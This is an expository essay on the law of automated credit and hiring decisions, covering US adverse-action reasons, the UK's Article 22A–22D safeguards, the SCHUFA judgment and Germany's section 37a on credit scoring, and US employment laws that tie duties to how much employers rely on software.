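The CFPB accepts two methods of choosing reasons from such a table. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Her largest shortfalls are 25 points for payment history and 12 for length of credit history, with debt only 2 points behind. The other compares her with all applicants, and her shortfalls are 35 for payment history, 25 for debt and 15 for length of credit history. A notice with two reasons would include debt under the second method but not under the first.

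Both notices describe the model accurately, but they could lead her to do different things. If paying off a credit card would raise her debt points from 120 to 130, she would reach 604 and get the loan. She would not learn this from the first notice. It would list her missed payments, which she cannot undo, and the length of her credit history, which only time can increase. The method shows where she differs from other people, which may not be where she could most easily gain six points.

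A stock reason can mislead her even more. Suppose the lender adds a factor based on how much of her income she withdraws in cash, and this factor takes her score below 600. The sample checklist has no box for cash withdrawals, so the lender ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". She might look for a better-paid job or ask for a smaller loan, but neither would change the factor that led to the refusal. In guidance from September 2023, the CFPB (2023) wrote that lenders may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons do not accurately identify the real ones.

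Reasons are harder to extract from models in which factors interact. Suppose a model deducts 30 points from applicants with both high debt and a new job, but nothing from those with only one of these. A common technique, Shapley values, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Here it assigns 15 points to debt and 15 to the job. If an applicant also loses 20 points for a short credit history, that would rank above both as a reason, although she could recover the full 30 by paying down her debt or staying in her job.

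The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. Explanations generated after the fact only approximate the model, and the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

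This demanding rule conflicts with part of the case for automation. Under Coglianese's thermometer test, an agency could use an opaque model if it had shown that the model was accurate. Under the CFPB's reading of credit law, a lender might have to give up a more accurate model for one it can explain. The loss of accuracy may be worth accepting, since an applicant can do nothing about a mistake she cannot identify, but a supporter who cares most about accuracy has to count it as a drawback.

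### What still binds American lenders

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, as its new leadership cut back on guidance. It is less clear whether the 2022 circular still stands, because the CFPB's website still displayed it in July 2026 with no note of withdrawal. Either way, the rules it interpreted still bind lenders. The statute requires specific reasons, Regulation B rules out "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason, and in August 2026 the official commentary still required lenders to disclose the factors they had actually scored. A lender could now argue more freely about how closely an explanation must match a complex model, but it could not argue that complexity excuses it from giving reasons.

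The CFPB made larger changes to the rules on discrimination in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April that took effect on 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to Husch Blackwell (2026), a law firm, the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

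None of this repealed the duty to give reasons, but it affects whether reasons are enough. Suppose a lender awards points for length of credit history, and this excludes many recent immigrants who would have repaid. Each of them could receive an accurate notice giving "length of credit history" as the reason, but none could tell from it that the factor excludes immigrants disproportionately. Only someone who compares many refusals could see the pattern. Under the effects test, a regulator who found it could require the lender to justify the factor, even without proof that anyone intended to discriminate.

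The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income borrowers, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. Since 2024, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

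A second CFPB rule, of 1 May 2026, dropped reasons for denial from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's summary of Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*. A refused business still gets its own explanation on the terms Regulation B sets, but researchers lose a way to compare explanations across lenders.

### The UK's right of challenge

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

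Under the old article, the lender with 3,000 refusals a month had to fit one of the three exceptions. It can now generally rely on its "legitimate interests", so it no longer has to explain why it does not hire seven officers. This legal basis lets an organisation use personal data for its own purposes unless the person's interests outweigh them. The Act rules out relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved public-interest purposes for which organisations need not balance their interests against the person's.

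Article 22C keeps the old safeguards (human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the result) and adds a duty to give the applicant information about the decision itself. The ICO explains in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, that a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified, which is far more than a stated reason such as "length of residence".

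The same guidance distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect and can stop it from being solely automated, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards at the person's request. As under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer who intervenes must have the authority to change the result, and should also consider anything the applicant adds. Checking a random sample of files does not satisfy the duty, because the applicant must be able to start the review herself.

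A lender can still avoid Article 22C by involving a person in the process, but the Act requires that involvement to be "meaningful". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) adds that it should occur in every case and before the lender applies the decision. Designing the system does not count, so the credit committee that set the cut-off at 0.9 is not meaningfully involved in each refusal, even though its choice determined the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

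Sensitive data remains under a rule closer to the old one. An organisation may base a significant automated decision on it only if one of two conditions holds:

- the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to its using;
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

An ordinary lender would struggle to show a substantial public interest in approving or refusing a car loan, so it would probably need consent. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), the rule also covers inferences. If a lender sets out to guess from someone's spending whether she is ill, it is processing health data even if the guess is wrong.

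The Act makes it easier for the lender to have a person consider the explanation of the applicant who was in hospital than to automate that step. If the lender adds a field for hospital stays so that its model can excuse missed payments, the model now uses health data and the stricter rule applies. If she instead explains her illness to a reviewer who then makes a real decision, the decision is not solely automated and the stricter rule does not apply, though the general rules on health data still do.

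The Act allows the police exemptions from the safeguards, for example where telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Parliament evidently accepted that people cannot use a right to challenge a decision they do not know about, and in those cases it required human reconsideration without a request.

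Organisations still lack final guidance on much of this. As of July, the ICO planned to publish its guidance on automated decisions in "Winter 2026", and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described that guidance as forthcoming. The ICO updated its separate guidance on sensitive data in November, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Courts will have to take account of a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

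### What an applicant can do with her reasons

The notice in the worked example is accurate, and the applicant's credit file correctly records three missed payments. In the United States she has nothing to dispute with the bureau except perhaps the missing context. She can write to the lender about the hospital, but the lender may ignore her. She can apply to another lender, but it may buy the same file. In the UK she can require someone with authority to consider her explanation. The British version of the view is thus a much better answer to the argument from unusual facts than the American one, provided the reviewer is willing to depart from the score.

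If one of the missed payments was a clerical error, the American procedure works better, but slowly. It would take 90 days if the lender took its full 30 days to refuse her, the bureau took 30 days to correct the file and a lender took another 30 days to decide on a new application. In the UK the lender must respond to a challenge within a month, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. Neither system suspends the refusal in the meantime.

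Both systems also depend on the refused person to act. The ICO asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may reveal a faulty system. But few changes might mean that the system is accurate, or that people did not understand the notice or had already borrowed elsewhere. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO examined automated recruitment and found that employers needed to be more transparent and to involve humans more consistently. Candidates who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to ask for a human review.

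An applicant whose lender ignores her challenge can complain to the regulator. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics threatened the ICO with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Applicants in both Britain and the United States can also sue, but a lawyer could easily cost more than the loan was worth.

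## The view that the score itself is the decision: credit bureaus in Europe

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must tell them that the credit bureau did not make the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bureau sometimes does make it. On this view, if lenders turn away almost everyone with a low score, the bureau makes the decision by calculating the score, even though it never sees the loan application and the lender issues the refusal.

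The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. It is a private company with data on more than 68 million people, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas). Banks, landlords, phone companies and online shops buy its scores to find out how likely a customer is to pay.

### Why the bureau might be the one deciding

Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants whose score falls below its cut-off. The officer who handles these files changes the result for five of the applicants, while the bureau could have changed it for most of them by calculating a different score. Anyone asking who had power over the outcome, regardless of job titles, would look at the bureau first.

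The bureau's influence also extends beyond one bank. If a loan officer misjudges an applicant, she can try another bank, where a different officer may disagree, but if her bureau score is poor, the next bank probably buys the same score. Competition corrects some mistakes by individual lenders but does much less to correct a mistake they all share.

A bureau can also change many people's prospects at once by revising its model. SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026, and vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints about it. People reported that very good or excellent ratings had dropped to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient". One of them had more than 300,000 euros in liquid assets. We can't tell from complaints how many ratings rose, or whether any lender refused someone as a result. A lender that adopts the new score has to choose a new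 cut-off, and can set it to offset a general fall in scores. But it can't easily restore one customer's place in the ranking, because it doesn't know why she lost it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruling usually called the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in outline, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

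OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took the matter to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

The Court of Justice took the article's three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. It found the score solely automated because SCHUFA's software produces it by profiling. Because the court applied this condition to how SCHUFA made the score, not to the bank's refusal, a bank can't take the score outside Article 22 merely by having an officer handle the file.

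The last condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, depended on what lenders do with the score. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on it, and had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that this met the condition, and that calculating a score is a decision in its own right where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. It did not check the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks, and it left national courts to establish how much a score mattered in other cases.

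The court then gave a practical reason for reading Article 22 this way. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank to explain the logic of the score, but the bank generally doesn't know it. SCHUFA does know it, but wouldn't have to explain it to her because it would have made no decision. The court saw this as a gap in legal protection and a way to get around the article.

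This is a good argument for making bureaus explain their scores, but a weaker one for saying that they decide, because it rests on what the bureau knows and not on what it controls. A legislator could have closed the gap just by requiring bureaus to explain their scores. Treating the score as a decision goes much further, since Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. A bureau normally has no contract with the people it scores, so it has to rely on their explicit consent or on a national law that authorises scoring. Section 31 of Germany's data protection act covered scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was good enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

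### The bureaus' answer

SCHUFA's reply to OQ, that it supplies information and its customers decide, has merit even if it also helps SCHUFA avoid liability. Suppose a bureau sends two lenders the same score of 0.88 for an applicant. The lender with a cut-off of 0.9 refuses her, while the one with a cut-off of 0.82 lends to her. It would be strange to say that the bureau refused her at the first and accepted her at the second, since the difference came from the lenders' margins.

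The judgment also makes a bureau's legal position depend on how its customers use the score, which the bureau may not know. The same score is a decision if the customer refuses everyone below a certain figure, but only information if the customer weighs it against payslips and savings. The bureau writes the contracts under which it sells scores, however, so it could require customers to disclose how they use them or forbid them to refuse people on the score alone.

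Some German appeal courts sided with the bureaus. In July 2025 the Munich Higher Regional Court heard a claimant who wanted to stop the scoring itself, and held that Article 22 protects people only from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the calculation of a probability (OLG München 2025). According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, judges on this side also pointed out that German law requires lenders to consider income, collateral and assets, so nobody may presume that the score determines the lender's decision.

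The last point is weaker than it seems, because a lender can comply by examining the income of everyone who passes the score and never opening the files of those who fail. PayTechLaw acknowledges that German law is unclear about how much weight the other factors must carry. This is especially contested for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers.

The bureaus are right that the lender has consequence authority and chose the rule under which a low score ends an application. But under that rule, an error in the score becomes an error in the refusal, and only the bureau can find it. That is a sound reason to give the bureau duties, whichever company we call the decision-maker.

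### A rejection within a minute

Regulators began to apply the judgment in 2025. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes an Austrian case that noyb helped to bring. A customer applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the contract and then rejected the customer within about a minute. The supplier had used a score called RiskIndicator from the credit bureau KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection.

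The authority concluded that both companies had made automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier's screening was necessary for entering into a contract. But KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no authorising law and no consent, so none of Article 22's exceptions covered the bureau. The authority prohibited it from calculating scores about this customer for automated decisions unless the customer consents. It also found that both companies had failed to provide enough information.

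The supplier wrote the rule and sent the rejection, yet it may keep screening customers automatically if it explains itself better. The credit bureau was one step further from the refusal, but it received the prohibition. The exceptions produce this result because only the supplier was going to have a contract with the customer, but it is still awkward for a theory that is supposed to be based on power over the outcome. In practice the order restrains the supplier too, since it can't use a score that nobody may send it. But the order covers only one person, and a bureau could comply by removing that person from its automated service and carrying on with everyone else.

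On 30 September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for failing to explain automated decisions. It did not fine the company for automating them. The company's software had rejected credit card applications without human involvement, and when customers asked why, the company answered with standard phrases. The case concerned a lender's own decisions, but a bureau whose score counts as a decision owes the same kind of explanation.

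### Proving that the score decided

A regulator can demand a company's records and find out what happened during that minute. A refused applicant who sues on her own has a letter from the bank and perhaps a copy of her data, but neither shows how the bank used the score.

German courts disagreed about how much proof of a score's influence to require. The Leipzig Regional Court held in 2024 that an abstract risk of a determining influence was enough. In April 2025 the Bayreuth Regional Court presumed, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), that a company that pays for a score lets it shape the decision, though the bureau could rebut this with evidence. The court awarded the claimant 3,000 euros. A month earlier the Bamberg Regional Court had awarded 1,000 euros and prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by purely automated means. The appeal courts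 in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined a particular refusal, and claimants there lost because they lacked it.

In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores, and the Dresden appeal court later ordered it to disclose how it weighted the main factors. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned those rulings on 21 October 2026 because the Dresden court had never established that the scores harmed anyone. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the claimants must show that they suffered a disadvantage, but that the court made this easier. If SCHUFA sent a company someone's score and the company turned that person down soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score played the determining role. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil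 stärkt Schuldner*.

The presumption could be wrong more often than right. Suppose SCHUFA scores all 1,000 applicants to a bank. The bank refuses 190 of the 200 who score below its cut-off, or 95 per cent, so it fits the Wiesbaden court's description. It also refuses 240 of the 800 who score above the cut-off, mostly because their incomes are too low. All 430 refused applicants can show a score followed by a refusal, but the presumption would be wrong for the 240 who scored above the cut-off.

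Even for the other 190, the figure of 95 per cent doesn't show that the score caused the refusals, since people with low scores often have low incomes too and the bank might have refused them anyway. A better test compares applicants just below the cut-off with applicants just above it, since the two groups are alike in most other ways. If the bank refuses 90 in 100 of the first group and 40 in 100 of the second, the score probably changed the result for about 50 in 100 of those just below. The bank has these figures. Neither the applicant nor SCHUFA does, but SCHUFA can ask the bank for them much more easily than she can. It therefore seems fair to presume in her favour and leave SCHUFA to produce the evidence, even though the presumption will often be mistaken.

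Berliner Zeitung reports that the court also considered the table of scores, rating levels and probabilities that SCHUFA sent the claimants in 2023, with a reference to its website. If the claimants are entitled to an explanation, this was not enough. The cases have gone back to Dresden, where the claimants can try to link their scores to actual refusals.

The presumption does not help someone who has not yet been refused. Martin Baumann of noyb said in the Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that making people show significant harm first would gradually erode their right to information. A tenant who could have found a mistake in January may discover it only after losing a flat in March. The GDPR's wording gives her some help, because it requires meaningful information about the logic "at least" where there is an automated decision. That wording leaves room for a wider duty but does not create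 one.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has taken the same view. In April 2019 a mail-order company bought a man's credit rating from a bureau, and two years later he asked the bureau for an explanation. A lower court ruled for him, reasoning that such a rating could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026, more than five years after his first request, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling because nobody had established that the company took any decision about him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The annulment left open whether he had a right to an explanation.

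### What a bureau has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data the bureau had used and how. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, because hardly anyone could follow it, but it might be enough to explain how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. A bureau that wants to keep something secret must show it to the authority or the court, which weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

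For a borrower this can be more useful than an American notice, which may leave out the factor she could most easily have changed.

The bureau can, however, explain only part of the refusal. It can tell the applicant with 594 points that paying off her credit card would have raised her score to 604, but it can't tell her that 604 would have been enough, because the lender set the cut-off at 600 and the bureau doesn't know it. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a bank that did not know the logic of the score and didn't address this situation, so the applicant may still need answers from both companies to learn what would have got her the loan.

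### Section 37a

Germany responded to the judgment with a new section 37a of its data protection act, which took effect on 20 November 2026 and replaces section 31. The text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the parliamentary committee on legal affairs. Section 37a creates an exception to Article 22 for scores that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract, and for bureaus' scores of a person's ability and willingness to pay. The legislature thus accepted that a score can be a decision and authorised such scores on conditions.

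The first group of conditions limits the inputs. Nobody may calculate such a score from:

- sensitive data;
- age, sex, name, or data from social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- addresses.

The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method, and scores about children are forbidden. Section 31 was much looser on addresses, banning their use only in scores that used nothing else. The rule on age differs from American credit law, which lets a statistically sound system use age within limits.

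These limits will make scores somewhat less accurate if the forbidden data predict repayment. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected that the ban on address data allows no exceptions, and argued that the draft did not provide the promised legal certainty. But an address can predict default because of who else lives nearby, which a customer can hardly change. A legislature can reasonably give up some accuracy to avoid scoring people on that basis.

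The far-right party AfD raised a different objection during the committee's deliberations. It argued that if a score without the forbidden data is less informative, lenders will offer better terms to people who consent to a fuller one, and most people will consent. The risk is real because Article 22's exception for explicit consent remains. Its size depends on whether consent counts as free when refusing means a more expensive loan.

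Section 37a also restricts which unpaid bills a bureau may count. These include claims that a court has confirmed or the debtor has acknowledged. A bureau may also count a claim the debtor has not disputed, if she has received at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks ago, and a warning that a bureau might take the debt into account. These precautions are sensible, but they would not have protected the applicant who spent eleven weeks in hospital. The reminders would have sat unopened at her home, and the four weeks would have passed without her disputing the claim.

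Whoever calculates a score must disclose, on request, the data and criteria used, the scores produced and who received them, and how informative the particular score is. They must also disclose the weighting of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most. This is roughly what SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ.

It is less clear who can demand this disclosure. Reuters reported that the new law does not make disclosure depend on a refusal, and the law's paragraph on disclosure does not mention one. However, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution that Germany's data protection authorities adopted on 26 November, takes the position that section 37a applies directly only to automated decisions. If courts apply the October rulings to that phrase, a person may have to show a refusal. The question may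 be less pressing in practice, because SCHUFA's free data copy will include such information for scores that companies request from 20 November onwards, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new rules*, which relies on *Der Spiegel*.

The authorities' resolution also makes clear that section 37a only lifts a prohibition. A bureau still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases for processing personal data, such as legitimate interests. Even when a score falls outside Article 22, the authorities expect companies that rely on legitimate interests to take the lists of forbidden and restricted data into account, so a bureau gains little by arguing that its score is not a decision.

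### Which company provides the human?

Section 37a gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view, and have a human make a decision. They have these rights against "a controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines how and why to process personal data. Both the bureau and the lender can be controllers.

Which of them she gets makes a great difference. A bureau employee can correct an entry or recalculate the score but cannot lend her money, while a lender's employee can accept her explanation about the hospital and approve the loan without changing the score. The wording refers to the decision that rests on the score, which fits the lender better. But the committee wrote in its report that it expected section 37a to affect only about a dozen companies, far fewer than buy scores, so the drafters seem to have had bureaus in mind.

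They did not expect many challenges either. The report estimates that handling them would cost the whole economy an additional 170,000 euros a year. At the 58.40 euros an hour it assumes for disclosure requests, that would pay for about 2,900 hours, or about 8,700 twenty-minute reviews.

Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can obtain human intervention from the lender itself if its assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. A lender that rejects her application must tell her about the automated processing and her right to have a human assess her case.

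The directive applies when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so an applicant does not have to establish, as she would under Article 22, that the decision was solely automated or that a score played a determining role. The bank in the example above therefore owes a review to the people it refused for their income as well as to those it refused for their score, as long as software processed their data in the assessment. The directive also places the human reviewer at the company that has consequence authority. It does not suspend the refusal during the review, and it does not cover a flat or a phone contract that involves no credit, so section 37a remains important in those cases.

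Germany transposed the directive in the same act that introduced section 37a. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) adds a duty to tell borrowers when a lender has used automated processing to personalise its offer. This helps people who receive a loan on worse terms and would not think they had been refused. The new rules also prohibit a lender from granting a loan unless the borrower is likely to repay it. That limits a sympathetic reviewer's discretion, although a repayment probability of 0.88 presumably counts as "likely" on any ordinary reading.

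### Regulating the inference itself

Except for the limits on inputs, all of these rules help people only after some kind of decision has been made. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different starting point in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data they provide but very little over what companies conclude from it. They also argued that the Court of Justice had not treated this law as a means of checking whether those conclusions are accurate.

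Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which either damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. A credit score belongs to the second kind because nobody can check, when a bureau calculates it, whether the applicant will repay. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the intended purpose. It would also have to show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

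Under the rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, people who want an explanation have to connect a score to an actual decision. A right to reasonable inferences would avoid this problem because they could challenge the score as soon as it existed. Section 37a already adopts part of the idea. Its ban on using addresses is a judgement about which data are acceptable, and its requirement of a recognised statistical method concerns reliability.

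The German example also shows a difficulty with the proposal: someone must judge what is acceptable, and it is unclear who should. If companies justify their own inferences in advance, they will usually find them reasonable, and regulators will have time to examine only a few. If the legislature writes a list, everyone knows the rule, but the list will be too strict in some cases and out of date in others. A bureau barred from using addresses might instead use which local shops someone has accounts with, which reveals much the same thing, and the legislature would have to add that to the list.

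Like Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision, this right would be hard for a single person to enforce, because she would need data about other people that only the bureau and its customers have. A consumer organisation or a regulator could use it much more effectively.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal also leaves the cut-off unchanged. Suppose the applicant proves that the bureau relied on an unacceptable factor, and the bureau recalculates her score without it. If her score rises from 0.88 to 0.89 but remains below the cut-off, the lender will still refuse her even though she won her case.

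## The view that safeguards should grow with reliance on the output: employment

The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment each set a single threshold. Strict rules apply only when a decision rests solely on software, or when a score plays a determining role. American legislators have recently set different thresholds, mostly for employment, and a California statute signed in September 2026 sets two. Supporters of these laws think that the more an employer relies on a system, the more the employer should owe the people affected.

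### The case for degrees

Four employers could buy the same test of how well applicants will do a job and use it differently. The first uses the result only to break ties, the second counts it as a fifth of the total mark, the third interviews only the applicants who pass, and the fourth hires the highest scorers without meeting them. A law that covered only the fourth employer would not apply to the third, even though the test rules out most of the third's applicants. If the law instead imposed the same duties on all four, the first would have to pay for audits and reviewers for a test that changes perhaps one in a hundred of its hiring decisions.

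Scaling duties with reliance also gives employers less reason to hire token reviewers. If complying with an all-or-nothing law costs an employer $100,000 a year, and an employee who clicks "confirm" costs $20,000, the employer saves $80,000 by hiring the employee and escaping the law. If a second tier imposes duties costing $70,000 on employers that rely mainly on a system, hiring the employee saves only $10,000.

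However, somebody has to measure reliance, and the weight an employer gives the output is an obvious but poor measure. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, gives an example in which an employer tells a rejected candidate that a system's score counted equally with the scores of the employees who interviewed her. Suppose the pass mark is 65, the system gave her 40 and three interviewers gave her 80 each. If that means each of the four scores counts for a quarter, she has 70 and passes. If it means the system counts for half and the interviewers share the other half, she has 60 and fails.

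Even a weight of one half can understate the system's influence, because interviewers often give candidates similar marks. If the interview averages run from 70 to 80 and the system's scores run from 20 to 90, the interviews can change a candidate's total by at most 5 points, while the system can change it by up to 35. The system's scores would then determine the outcome of nearly every comparison between candidates, despite the equal weights.

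### Who rejected the other 450?

Suppose a company advertises one post and receives 500 applications. A vendor's tool ranks them by predicted fit, and a recruiter opens the top 50. She interviews six people and hires one. The 450 applicants whose files she never opened get a standard rejection email.

The recruiter didn't assess any of the 450 applicants. The tool ranked them but did not recommend rejecting anyone. The company turned the ranking into a cut-off by giving the recruiter time to read only 50 files. That cut-off explains why the applicant in 51st place was rejected, since the recruiter would have read her file if there had been time for one more or if one person above her had not applied. The applicant in 480th place receives the same email, but the tool's inference explains that rejection, since only a different ranking would have helped.

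The best answer is that the company rejected all 450 applicants, because it alone had consequence authority and it chose the arrangement. But no one at the company considered whether to reject any particular applicant. In Europe, the rejected applicants could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the ranking was itself a decision.

The tool did not necessarily make applicants worse off. At three minutes a file, reading all 500 would take 25 hours, and a recruiter without that time would have skipped most of them anyway. Suppose 60 of the 500 applicants are suitable and the tool puts 30 of those in the top 50. Fifty files chosen at random would include six suitable applicants on average, so the tool raises the chance that the recruiter reads a suitable applicant's file from 10 to 50 per cent. But as with a shared credit score, the tool may miss the other 30 again at every employer that uses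 it.

### Where each law draws the line

Legislators use different words for how much reliance triggers duties. The rows below run roughly from the least reliance to the most. The dates and most of the comparison come from a National Law Review survey (2026).

| Law | Operative words | In force | Does it reach the 450? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules | Helping a person decide is enough | October 2025 | Yes |
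| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | January 2027 | Yes |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | "substantial factor" | October 2026 | Very probably |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | January 2023 | Yes |
| California SB 947 | "primarily relies"; "rely solely" | July 2027 | No, it covers discipline and dismissal |
| California privacy regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" | January 2027 | Yes |

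The civil rights rules can set the lowest threshold because they concern discrimination, which is unlawful however the employer does it. The other laws create new duties, so their thresholds matter more. Connecticut's phrase, "substantial factor," is also used in negligence cases, where such a factor need not be the only cause of an injury or even the main one. A ranking that determines whose application gets read should easily qualify.

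### New York: an audit nobody has to pass

New York City's law covers tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" as any of three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. The 450 fall under the first, because their rank alone determined whether anyone read their files. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight falls under none of the three, even if the score determines the outcome of nearly every comparison between candidates.

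The employer must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates. If 30 of 250 men and 20 of 250 women reach the top 50, the rates are 12 and 8 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it does not give the 450 candidates outside the top 50 a right to have anyone read their applications.

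The evidence on compliance is discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers' silence is hard to interpret. Some may have broken the law, but others may not use such tools, or may have concluded that their tools don't substantially assist the people making decisions. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it.

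The city mostly waited for complaints, but people who don't know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### California: involvement in three parts

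The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) defines the human side of the decision in more detail. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a technology "substantially" replaces human decision-making when a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
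- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter can meet all three conditions for the 50 applicants she reads, but she can't meet the second for the other 450, because she has looked only at their position in a list. The regulations define a significant decision as one that provides or denies an opportunity, and each of the 450 was denied one. This counts against the company's possible reply that she made one decision about the whole pool. On this reading, the rules cover the tool's use for nine-tenths of the applicants but not for the rest.

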